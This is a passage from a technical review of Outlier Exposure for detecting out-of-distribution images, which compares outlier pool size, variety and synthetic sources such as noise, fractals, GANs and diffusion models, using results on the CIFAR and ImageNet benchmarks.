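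The rest of the improvement is slow but shows no sign of a plateau in these figures. On CIFAR-100, plain OE's FPR95 fell by 4.8 points when the number of outliers rose from 1,000 to 5,000, and by another 6.9 points when it rose to 50,000. Both steps amount to roughly 7 points per tenfold increase. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell by about 2.4 points per tenfold increase. Each extra image adds less than the one before, but each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Classification accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-100, it was 76.1% with 1,000 outliers and 75.6% with 50,000.

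If that rate continued, going from 50,000 outliers to the 800,000 of the 2018 experiments would lower FPR95 by about another 8 points on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference, which suggests that the gains flatten somewhere above 50,000, at least in a ten-epoch run. In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the whole auxiliary set, Tiny ImageNet, and reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than with 50,000 outliers. But Tiny ImageNet has only 100,000 training images, so this tests a doubling at most.

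Random sampling may explain why a small set does so well. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a random sample of 50,000 images contains about 250 from each class, and a random sample of 1,000 still contains about five. If Zhu and colleagues sampled at random, their smaller sets still covered nearly all the same kinds of content.

NTOM and POEM lost much more than OE on CIFAR-10 when the pool shrank. They also did worse than OE with the full pool, and the loss function may be partly responsible. Zhu and colleagues trained both with an energy-based objective. When they ran NTOM with MSP instead, its FPR95 with the full pool fell from 17.8% to 13.0%.

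The average also hides large differences between test sets. On CIFAR-100, OE with the full set accepted fewer than 0.1% of the anomalies from two of the scene collections, iSUN and LSUN-R (a resized version of LSUN). On Places365, another scene collection, it accepted 77.4%, compared with 82.3% for MSP without outliers. More outliers can hardly reduce an error that is already near zero, and if 100,000 outliers barely help on a test set, 200,000 of the same sort are unlikely to help much more.

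### A steeper curve, and why it is steeper

Zhu and colleagues also drew a second set of curves, using only the Tiny ImageNet images that a model most easily recognises as outliers. In these curves, plain OE does far worse with small sets. All the results are for CIFAR-10.

| FPR95, easiest outliers only | 50,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 19.9% | 19.9% | 21.9% | 26.2% | 31.3% |
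| NTOM | 19.9% | 22.3% | 24.1% | 25.9% | 29.0% |
| POEM | 20.3% | 21.4% | 21.8% | 28.1% | 27.4% |
| DivOE | 16.0% | 15.8% | 16.8% | 17.5% | 21.0% |

With 5,000 outliers, plain OE has an FPR95 of 31.3% here and 15.2% in the earlier table. The choice of images may explain the difference. The easiest 5,000 are easier on average than the easiest 50,000, so both the number of outliers and their distance from the decision boundary change along this curve.

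The size of the outlier set also changes the batches. To give every method the same number of outliers, Zhu and colleagues trained on 90% of the available set in each epoch and adjusted the number of outliers per batch to fit, while keeping the number of normal images fixed. This gave about 115 outliers for every 128 normal images with a set of 50,000, but only 11 or 12 with a set of 5,000. With the smaller set, the network therefore saw a tenth as many outliers in total, and the average outlier loss in each batch was about three times as noisy. The curves show the combined effect of an outlier set that is small, easy and thinly spread through training, so they are a poor guide to the effect of number alone.

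Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the count at 50,000. Each set combined the 40,000 easiest images with 10,000 from a different part of the ranking. FPR95 ranged from roughly 15% to 18% and was lowest for the set they call the most diversified. By "diversified" they mean that a set reaches closer to the decision boundary, not that it contains more kinds of object.

### 300,000 random images against 15 million photographs

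Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) most directly compare the effects of pool size and content in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using as outliers either 300K Random Images or YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs. They scored each image by its largest logit and averaged the AUROC over five runs.

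| AUROC by test anomalies | No outliers | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| LSUN-R (scenes, resized) | 96.1% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 95.5% | 98.6% | 94.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 91.6% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Average | 94.4% | 98.6% | 97.6% |

The pool of 300,000 random images did better on average than the YFCC pool, which was 50 times larger, so repeating outliers evidently did little harm. The network goes through 10 million normal images in 200 epochs. With an equal number of outliers, it would see each of the random images about 33 times, but most of the YFCC photographs once or not at all.

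The margin is only one point, though, and it depends on which test sets go into the average. Training with YFCC-15M gave better results on textures and Places365 but worse results on LSUN-R and iSUN, where it did worse than training without any outliers. Places365, LSUN-R and iSUN are all scene photographs, so subject matter can't explain the split. It might come from how each dataset's makers shrank their photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, since a network can learn to recognise the traces that resizing leaves.

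The gap was larger in a harder kind of test, in which the anomalies are classes from the same or a closely related dataset. For example, when the network learned six CIFAR-10 classes and had to reject the other four, the AUROC was 96.3% with the 300,000 images, 92.5% with no outliers and 90.4% with the 15 million photographs. When it learned four CIFAR-10 classes and had to reject 50 CIFAR-100 classes, the figures were 98.7%, 91.8% and 89.3%, in the same order. So adding millions of photographs can make a detector worse. CIFAR and the 300,000 images both come from the tiny-images scrape, which probably gave the smaller pool an advantage unrelated to its size. Wang and colleagues conclude that OE succeeds when the outliers resemble the anomalies in the test.

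#### The recipe moves the result more than the pool does

In the supplement to the same paper, Wang and colleagues report another run with 300K Random Images, using the official OE training settings instead of their own. The average AUROC on the six test sets was 88.0%, compared with 98.6% under their recipe. Changing the settings therefore lowered AUROC by more than ten points, while going from 300,000 images to 15 million lowered it by one. The 88.0% is also below the 94.4% that their recipe reaches without outliers.

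They also trained on CIFAR-100, where OE did not improve the average AUROC, which was 79.6% with outliers and 79.8% without. With OE, AUROC rose from 85.2% to 94.3% on house numbers but fell from 81.6% to 73.2% on LSUN-R.

In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also trained on CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images and tested on the same six sets of anomalies. OE raised their average AUROC from 74.3% to 90.1%. The two groups' OE results differ by ten points even though they used the same outlier pool, but their networks and training settings were different. Anyone comparing pool sizes across papers should expect differences of about that size from the training alone.

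#### A case where the larger pool won

Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with a much larger pool, called INRC, made of small images cut from ImageNet photographs. OE's average FPR95 (again counting normal images as positive) fell from 47.1% to 10.0%, a far bigger change than any in Zhu and colleagues' curves, but the number of images may not be the reason.

Results on the individual test sets suggest that much of the improvement came from the source of the images. On LSUN-R and iSUN, FPR95 fell from 45.7% and 48.6% to zero. Zhu and colleagues got below 0.1% on both with Tiny ImageNet, which has fewer images than the 300K set but also consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Outliers from ImageNet apparently reduce FPR95 to nearly zero on these two test sets whether there are 100,000 of them or many more.

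The number or variety of outliers may have helped more on the other test sets. With INRC, OE accepted 8.8% of the texture images and 30.9% of the Places365 scenes. With Tiny ImageNet, it accepted 54.1% and 77.4% in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. INRC covers a broader range of ImageNet content than Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra images or the extra classes helped. The two groups also trained differently.

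### Does a larger pool help on ImageNet?

The results on full-size photographs are less encouraging, and neither of the groups that tested OE on them varied the number of outliers while keeping the source the same. Zhu and colleagues trained on the standard ImageNet classes and took outliers from ImageNet-21K, which covers about 21,000 classes. OE reached an AUROC of 81.6% and an FPR95 of 61.9%, compared with 76.7% and 75.2% for the MSP baseline. But the baseline's network was a much less accurate classifier (68.7% against 75.9%), so part of the difference may not come from the outliers. VOS, which synthesises artificial outliers from the normal data instead of using real ones, is a fairer comparison because its network had 76.2% accuracy. It scored 79.0% and 74.0%, so OE's millions of candidate photographs improved AUROC by less than three points over VOS. On CIFAR-100, with a pool of at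 most 100,000 outliers, OE improved AUROC by about 16 points over MSP.

Wang and colleagues trained a larger network, a ResNet-50, with outliers from either Places, a set of scene photographs, or YFCC-15M. They used ImageNet classes outside the standard thousand as anomalies, divided into an easy and a hard half by their similarity to the training classes. Training without outliers gave an AUROC of 80.3% on the easy half and 75.1% on the hard half. Places raised these slightly, to 82.4% and 75.6%, while YFCC-15M lowered them to 79.4% and 72.6%.

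OE reduced detection performance more when the normal data was a narrow specialist category. A network trained on some bird species had to reject other species, and on the easy half of the test its AUROC fell from 88.3% without outliers to 79.2% with Places and 75.2% with YFCC-15M. For aircraft models the figures were 90.7%, 88.4% and 74.2%. Photographs of unrelated scenes, such as beaches, contain little information about how one warbler differs from another, even when there are 15 million of them. It is less clear why they make the detector worse. The network may use its capacity to separate birds from everything else, or the training recipe may suit these datasets badly, as it did in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

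The paper's overall averages make OE look even weaker because they include distorted photographs and artistic renderings of the training classes, which still count as ID when OOD is defined by label.

### Separating number from variety

Larger scrapes usually contain more kinds of outliers, so variety and number tend to grow together. Both increased when Hendrycks and colleagues used more CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10, and AUPR rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to about 85% with 30 or 50. The gain could have come from either or both.

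The same kind of classifier had an average AUPR of 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with the tiny-images pool. Ten CIFAR-100 classes, which contain only 5,000 training images, therefore gave about 60% of the full gain, and thirty classes gave about 80%. AUPR then stalls at around 85%, well short of what web images achieve, although going from 30 classes to 50 adds another 10,000 images. These comparisons assume that the averages cover the same test anomalies, which may not be true because CIFAR-100 is usually one of the test sets.

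The second is the Tiny ImageNet curve. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of outliers from 5,000 to 50,000, OE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 97.3% to 97.8%. Going from 10 to 30 classes of CIFAR-100 only tripled the number of images, yet it raised AUPR by 6.6 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because AUPR and AUROC are on different scales and the experiments used different outliers. Still, the evidence favours variety as the main cause of the gain from 10 to 30 classes, and suggests that further CIFAR-100 classes soon stop adding new variety.

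Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of variety while keeping the number of outliers fixed. They used the features of a pre-trained network to group the 300K Random Images into six clusters of similar images. They then trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with each of their equally sized outlier sets, including one drawn from a single cluster and one drawn evenly from all six. The even set gave a much lower FPR95 than the single-cluster set on the six standard sets of anomalies. With the single-cluster set, more anomalies received scores typical of normal images.

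This is the cleanest evidence that variety itself matters, because the two sets had the same size and came from the same pool. However, a single cluster might happen to be far from CIFAR-100 or from the test anomalies, and that distance may partly explain the result. Repeating the test with each of the six clusters would show whether every narrow set does badly or only some do.

#### Why ten classes can fail where one class succeeds

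Two results about narrow outlier sets seem to contradict each other. A CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing from using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as outliers, but Liznerski and colleagues found that outliers from a single class were enough for fairly good one-vs-rest detection on CIFAR-10. The results probably differ because of how much the detector has to learn and what the test requires.

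If the normal class is ships, a one-vs-rest detector can learn a lot from any other class. The features that separate ships from flowers, such as water, horizontal lines and a blue-grey background, also separate ships from most other things, so learning this one contrast helps against all nine anomaly classes.

The CIFAR-100 classifier's normal images include people, fish, trees, furniture and vehicles, so they share no feature, such as water, that the outliers lack. CIFAR-10's ten classes are unfamiliar objects that fall between the familiar ones. The classifier can satisfy the objective by learning to recognise those ten, as it would ten more classes, and still be confident about a texture or a house number. The test anomalies include textures, house numbers, noise and scenes, which CIFAR-10 does not resemble.

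Training on 50,000 outlier images from ten classes can help a detector less than training on 50,000 varied scraped images, and one outlier class can be enough when the normal data is narrow. A detector seems to need more kinds of outliers when its normal data is broader or when it will encounter a wider range of anomalies.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Extra outliers can be useless if they all lie on one side of the normal data. For example, suppose each input is a point on a plane. Normal points scatter around the origin with a variance of 1 in each direction, training outliers scatter in the same way around (3, 0), and test anomalies scatter around (0, 3).

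A detector that learns to separate the normal points from the training outliers will score each point by its horizontal coordinate, because the two groups differ in nothing else. A random training outlier lies further right than a random normal point 98.3% of the time, so this score separates the two groups well. But the horizontal coordinates of the test anomalies have the same mean and spread as those of normal points, so the detector ranks anomalies against normal points no better than chance, and its AUROC is 50%. Adding a million more outliers around (3, 0) would only bring the dividing line closer to vertical.

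The detector's shape is not to blame. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

$$\log\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} = 3x_1 - 4.5$$

which contains no $x_2$ at all. Even a very flexible network trained on unlimited data would converge on this score, if it did nothing except separate the two groups. The fault lies in where the outliers are.

Now suppose the training outliers come in equal numbers from around (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). A point is then suspicious if it is far from the origin in any of these directions, and the detector can learn something close to distance from the centre. For a normal point, the probability of lying further out than a distance $r$ is $e^{-r^2/2}$. Averaging this over the anomalies gives the chance that a normal point outranks an anomaly, so

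$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-9/4} \approx 94.7\%$$

The improvement from 50% to about 95% doesn't require more outliers, because the same total can be divided among the four places.

In the intermediate cases, adding variety does not steadily improve detection. With outliers only on the left and right, the detector learns to flag points that are far out horizontally, and its AUROC on the anomalies above the origin is still 50%. If a third group is added below the origin, the detector learns to treat low points as anomalous and high ones as normal. Its AUROC then drops to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing, until a fourth group is added. A larger and more varied outlier set can therefore make a particular kind of anomaly harder to catch, which may be part of what happened to LSUN-R and iSUN when Wang and colleagues trained with YFCC-15M.

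Detecting anomalies in images is easier than in this example in one way, because a network's features are not independent directions, and a feature it learns from one group of photographs often helps with others. That is how a few hundred random photographs can be enough for a one-vs-rest detector. But it is also harder, because images have many more directions. If the normal data varied in 10 independent directions and an anomaly still differed by 3 in only one of them, plain distance from the centre would give an AUROC of about 85%. With 100 directions it would give about 67%, because harmless variation in the other directions hides the difference. A detector in that position needs outliers from which it can learn which directions matter, and more outliers from the same place can't provide that.

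## Can noise, textures, fractals or generated images replace real photographs?

Noise is mostly a poor substitute for photographs, although outliers made by damaging part of a training image have done better. Generated outliers work nearly as well as real ones on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 they beat one widely used set of real outliers by some measures. Some of those results rely on an image generator trained on a huge number of web photographs. There is little direct evidence on textures and fractals. With a good substitute, researchers would not have to scrape the web for images, some of which may be offensive or show the training classes. It might also help with specialist data, such as close-ups of factory parts, where training on random photographs helps a detector little.

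### Why a network can memorise noise

Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outliers by adding noise to training images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. They mention this only briefly, without figures, and limit the claim to complex training images, so the result may not apply to handwritten digits.

A network can succeed at this task without learning anything about what the images show. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the noise adds an independent random value with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel. The difference now includes noise from both pixels, so its standard deviation rises to

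$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.1^2+0.1^2}=0.15$$

A single filter in the network's first layer can subtract each pixel from its neighbour. A 32 by 32 colour image has nearly 3,000 horizontal pairs of neighbours, and averaging the size of their differences is enough to separate most noisy images from clean ones. The network can then learn to give low-confidence predictions for every noisy image, after which training on them has no further effect. But a photograph of a house number is about as smooth as one of a truck, so the classifier remains as confident about it as before.

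Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the network at first took a similar shortcut in their text experiments, relying on superficial differences between the outlier text and the training text. Detection improved significantly once they preprocessed the outlier text to look more like the training text.

Training on photographs, however, does help a network reject noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with web photographs as outliers, its FPR95 (here the share of normal images falsely flagged) fell from 14.4% to 0.7% on Gaussian noise. It fell from 47.6% to 0.5% on Rademacher noise, in which every value is randomly plus or minus one, and from 16.2% to 0.6% on artificial blobs. To separate web photographs from the ten classes, the network probably has to learn to be confident only when an image contains features of a class, which noise lacks.

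### Smoothed noise and worst-case noise

Blurring the noise weakens the simplest shortcut for recognising it, which is to compare neighbouring pixels. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) starts with uniform random pixels, blurs them with a Gaussian filter whose width varies between 1 and 2.5, and stretches the result to fill the range from 0 to 1. If the width *s* is the filter's standard deviation in pixels, blurring raises the correlation between neighbouring pixels from zero to about $e^{-1/(4s^2)}$, which is 0.78 at a width of 1 and 0.96 at 2.5. The blurred images look like soft clouds of colour, but a network can still recognise them by their lack of sharp edges.

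Hein and colleagues used artificial images as their only training outliers. They made half of them by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform noise. In the simpler of their two methods, the network learns to be unsure about these images as they are. In the other, called ACET, an algorithm searches around each noise image for the nearby image that makes the network most confident, and training penalises that confidence:

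$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{noise}}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_c\,\log f_c(u)\right]$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, $z$ is a noise image, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the search may make to any pixel value. Half of each training batch was noise. Hein and colleagues were concerned that a network could adapt too closely to the particular noise it was trained on, especially with the simpler method, and they searched for confident errors partly to check for this. They mainly wanted low confidence far from the training data, so noise was a reasonable choice of outlier. Whether noise also helps with photographs of unfamiliar things is a separate question.

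*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) compares two versions of ACET, one trained with images from 80 Million Tiny Images as starting points and the other with uniform noise. The version trained on tiny images did better on the standard detection tests. It also did better in a worst-case test that searched around uniform noise for confident errors, even though the other version had trained on such noise. The two versions also seem to have differed in the shape of the search region, so the outliers may not explain the whole gap. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), a later paper that covers ACET, treats natural images as the generic kind of outlier and uses the tiny images to represent them.

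### Scrambled photographs

Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph keeps its colours but destroys what it depicts. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues, 2022) compared shuffled photographs with intact ones as outliers. The researchers trained a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 without class labels, by training one copy of the network to match another's output for a different crop of the same image. The network sorts images into 4,096 artificial classes, and an extra loss pushes its output for each outlier towards equal probabilities, much as OE does. The outlier photographs were first shrunk to CIFAR's size so that the network could not distinguish them by their resolution.

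The table gives the average AUROC on eight sets of test anomalies. One of these, STL10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 (all but monkeys), so most of its images are not really anomalies. The last column averages the other seven sets.

| Outliers | Average AUROC | Without STL10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet photographs, all pixels shuffled | 88.9% | 91.8% |
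| ImageNet photographs, cut into 16 pieces and rearranged | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, cut into 4 pieces and rearranged | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 300,000 tiny images, cleaned of familiar classes | 93.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 training images, rotated | 92.0% | 95.2% |

Training with shuffled photographs was worse than training with no outliers, while the same photographs left intact helped a little. The two sets have the same colours, so the difference must come from the arrangement of the pixels. Photographs cut into four pieces did worst even though they kept most of their local detail, perhaps because the network learned to detect the seams. But the gaps are small, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

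The rotated images required no extra data collection, and they did better than ImageNet photographs when STL10 is left out. Rotation produces useful outliers only if the rotated image no longer looks normal. A horse on its side looks unusual, but an apple or a plate looks much the same when rotated. On CIFAR-100, adding rotated training images to rotated ImageNet photographs did not improve results on the near test, which used CIFAR-10 as the anomalies.

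### Damaging part of a training image

Scrambling has worked better when most of the image stays intact. In *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, Regmi (2024) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on outliers made by shuffling the 10% of an image's pixels that most affected the classifier's answer, aiming to destroy the object but keep its surroundings. For CIFAR-10, Regmi shuffled randomly chosen pixels.

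On CIFAR-100, this reached an average AUROC of 91.4%, compared with 86.8% for OE with Tiny ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, OE was slightly better on house numbers (99.1% against 98.6%) but much worse on handwritten digits (86.4% against 99.7%) and iSUN scenes (83.8% against 99.8%).

Regmi changed other parts of the training too, so this result does not show that shuffled pixels work better as training outliers than photographs. The method also rescales each of the network's feature vectors to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. When Regmi replaced this with another normalisation and kept the shuffled outliers, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 85.3%, below the OE result. The OE baseline also looks weak. Regmi's CIFAR-100 classifier with OE had an AUROC of 87.4% on iSUN. With outliers from the same source, Zhu and colleagues' detector accepted almost none of the iSUN anomalies at the FPR95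 threshold, which implies an AUROC of at least about 95%.

A comparison within Regmi's own method is more informative about the outliers. Regmi trained a network to recognise 150 car models and tested it on 46 others. When the outliers were made by shuffling the influential pixels, the AUROC was 85.4%, lower than the 87.1% of an ordinary classifier scored by MSP and about the same as OE with scene photographs (85.6%). Regmi then changed each influential pixel in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of the correct class, far enough to break up the object's appearance, and the AUROC rose to 91.9%. The classifier tends to be confident about these outliers, so they are harder to reject than those with shuffled pixels.

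Altered images can also supply a kind of outlier that is hard to collect. The Waterbirds dataset contains birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most land birds over land. A network can learn to classify birds by the background, and it may then confidently label an empty stretch of water a waterbird. Regmi makes outliers by damaging the pixels that matter most, which breaks up the bird but keeps the water. With these outliers, the AUROC for detecting backgrounds without birds was 97.4%, compared with 92.6% for OE with photographs of cars and 77.2% for MSP without outliers. The car photographs contain neither the birds nor the backgrounds that the network confuses.

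### Textures and fractals

Direct tests of textures or fractals as the outlier set are scarce. Textures usually appear among the test anomalies, and fractals usually appear as an ingredient of normal training images. The best-known example of the latter is PixMix, a method that blends fractals into photographs to make a classifier more robust. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, use it as a first step and write the blend as

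$$x^*=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)\,x_{fractal}$$

where λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. The blended image keeps its original label, so a dog mixed half and half with a fractal is still a dog. An OE network would learn the reverse about a fractal, because a fractal outlier has no class and the network should be unsure about it. PixMix can improve anomaly detection, but this does not tell us whether fractals would make good outliers.

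Jung and colleagues build their outliers from the blended images, so their work comes closer to testing fractals. When they left out the fractal step, their FPR95 (the share of anomalies wrongly accepted as normal) rose from 6.0% to 11.25% on one set of scene photographs. But the step changes both the images the classifier learns from and the outliers, and either change could explain the difference.

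Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs are informative outliers because they have structure at many scales. Fractals would be a useful test of this idea because they have such structure too but show no objects. If a detector trained on fractals did as well as one trained on photographs, the structure would be enough. Textures have fine detail but little overall layout. They might do worse on small images, where the best single outliers for the hypersphere classifier seem to work mostly through broad colour and layout. A fair test would use equal numbers of fractals, textures and photographs, with the same network and training.

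### Outliers from GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images and a second network to tell them from real ones. In 2018, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier alongside a GAN that aimed to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary, and taught the classifier to be unsure about them. Hendrycks and colleagues ran this method with its published code, then fine-tuned the resulting network with real outliers. FPR95 below is the share of normal images falsely flagged as outliers.

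| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| GAN outliers | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN outliers, then real outliers | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN images improved AUROC slightly on both datasets but made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10. Training on real photographs afterwards brought a much larger gain. The network in the last row had already trained on GAN images, so that row doesn't directly compare the two kinds of outlier, but it does show that GAN images alone achieved less than half of the available improvement.

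Lee and colleagues tuned their method separately for each set of test anomalies, which is impossible when the anomalies are unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings for every set, so the GAN might have done better with careful tuning. They also left out larger images and text, because the GANs of the time could not generate these reliably. Lee and colleagues noted that a GAN can be a better source of outliers than a dataset such as SVHN. But SVHN contains only house numbers, so this may not hold for photographs in general.

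Later researchers found that a generator can be useful without being trained on photographs. They feed random numbers into an untrained generator and adjust it only so that inputs far apart produce images far apart. Images from several clusters of inputs act as imitation classes, and images from elsewhere act as outliers. The classifier learns to separate the two groups, while another loss pulls the features of each imitation class towards those of a real class. This method gave an average AUROC of 97.1% on CIFAR-10 and 87.3% on CIFAR-100. With BigGAN, a much stronger generator, the figures rose to 97.9% and 91.3%, so generator quality mattered more on CIFAR-100, the harder task.

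### Outliers without images

Some methods generate outliers as feature vectors instead of images. VOS fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the features of each class and samples unlikely points from it. NPOS finds training images whose nearest neighbours are relatively far away, samples new points around them and keeps the least likely ones. Neither needs a collection of outside images, although Jung and colleagues point out that NPOS depends on a good feature extractor.

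Synthetic outliers from VOS did much worse than photographs in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). On CIFAR-10, FPR95 (the share of anomalies wrongly accepted) was 30.6% with VOS and 4.0% with OE on 300K Random Images. On CIFAR-100, it was 72.0% with VOS and 47.0% with OE. Classification accuracy was slightly better with VOS, at 77.2% against 75.0% on CIFAR-100.

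Jung and colleagues argue that VOS fails because its outliers lie too close to the training data and sometimes overlap with it. Their method, ARES, creates outliers further from the training data. It blends the training images with fractals, mixes the features of pairs of blended images, fits a single Gaussian to the results and keeps only the least likely samples as outliers. Training then pushes the scores of normal images and outliers apart.

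ARES had an average FPR95 of 8.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.3% for VOS in the same experiments. But Jung and colleagues trained ARES for 500 epochs, while most of the competing methods had 100. When they trained ARES for 100 epochs, its FPR95 was 13.5%, still far better than VOS. They did not compare ARES with plain OE on real outliers.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, often guided by a text description. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) uses such a model to make outliers for a classifier. Its method, *Dream-OOD*, learns how the training images relate to the numerical codes for their class names, then samples unusual codes from the edges of each class, which the diffusion model turns into images.

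The choice of where to sample matters a great deal. Adding Gaussian noise to the code for a class name tended to produce either ordinary members of the class or pictures that had little to do with it. Learned noise produced pictures unrelated to the training data. Both methods worked less well than Dream-OOD. A powerful generator can make almost any picture, so someone still has to decide which pictures would make useful outliers.

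The researchers also compared Dream-OOD with real outliers under the same training configuration. On CIFAR-100, training with 100,000 generated images gave better results at one strict threshold, with an FPR95 of 40.3% compared with 54.3% for 300K Random Images. Training with the real images gave a slightly better ranking of anomalies overall, with an AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.2%. This is the most direct evidence that generated images can match real ones, but it covers only one dataset and one pool of photographs.

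### Have generated outliers caught up?

The table below compares the figures from Jung and colleagues with the OE result from *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They come from different experiments, but their VOS results are similar (30.6% and 32.3% on CIFAR-10, 72.0% and 71.6% on CIFAR-100), so a rough comparison is reasonable. FPR95 is the share of anomalies wrongly accepted.

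| Outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 57.7% | 90.9% | 83.9% | 73.5% |
| VOS (features) | 32.3% | 92.4% | 71.6% | 80.8% |
| NPOS (features) | 19.2% | 93.8% | 49.1% | 84.4% |
| Dream-OOD (diffusion) | 9.0% | 95.4% | 42.4% | 89.6% |
| ARES (features, with fractals) | 8.6% | 98.1% | 38.1% | 91.2% |
| 300K Random Images (real) | 4.0% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 89.4% |

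On CIFAR-10, real outliers gave the lowest FPR95, less than half that of the best generated outliers, although ARES was only half a point behind real outliers in AUROC. On CIFAR-100, both ARES and Dream-OOD did better than the 300,000 real images.

But those images are not the best real outliers for CIFAR-100. With Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set, Zhu and colleagues reached an FPR95 of 27.7%, and Jiang and colleagues reached 10.0% with a larger pool drawn from ImageNet. Both results depend heavily on test sets where training with ImageNet outliers gives almost perfect detection, and the training differed, so the gap may overstate the advantage of photographs. Generated outliers have overtaken one popular pool of real images on CIFAR-100, but it would be premature to say they have overtaken real outliers in general.

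Dream-OOD doesn't remove the need for real data either. Its image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned photographs scraped from the web, far more than any outlier set in these experiments. The classifier trains on 100,000 synthetic pictures, but their content derives from those photographs. Dream-OOD may still be a good option for someone who can download the generator and has no suitable photographs, but it can't show whether a detector could learn as much without anyone collecting web images. ARES is better evidence for that because it uses only fractals and the training images, though its long training and fractal-blended normal images make it hard to attribute its results to the outliers alone.

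On larger images, Regmi compared several kinds of artificial outlier for a classifier of 100 ImageNet classes. The average AUROC was 90.4% with Dream-OOD, 88.7% with VOS, and 88.8% with MSP, which used no outliers. Regmi's own method, which damages influential pixels in the training images, reached 94.0%. It makes outliers during training with little computation, whereas a diffusion model needs many steps for each image. Regmi also argues that a diffusion model is limited by what it has learned, so it may help little when the data is very unusual. The comparison included no real outliers, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods would match photographs on images of that size.

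## Do outliers close to the training classes teach more than distant ones?

Outliers close to the training classes usually teach a classifier more about difficult anomalies than distant ones do. However, they are a risky choice when there are only a few of them, and giving them extra weight can make a detector slightly worse at catching anomalies that look nothing like the training data. A good outlier looks like the training photographs but shows something else. If an outlier differs from them mainly because it was resized differently, the network can learn the wrong distinction.

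Hendrycks and colleagues argued that real and varied outliers were enough for OE, whereas earlier researchers had commonly assumed that outliers had to be synthetic or carefully chosen to lie near the training data. Their house-number classifier supports this, since training with web photographs, which look nothing like digits, made it an almost perfect outlier detector. But house numbers are easy to tell from most other things, so tests on classes that have close neighbours are more informative.

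### Three outlier sets for one classifier

Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with outliers from three sources: the house numbers of SVHN, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and artificial images they designed to be near CIFAR-100. They then tested how well the classifiers detected images from Tiny ImageNet, which was not a source of any of the outliers. The table also shows how well classifiers trained without the artificial images detected them. All figures are AUROC.

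| Outliers in training | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | Near images, ResNet-50 | Near images, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% | 56.4% | 62.7% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 82.8% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Generated near images | 84.4% | 85.6% | – | – |

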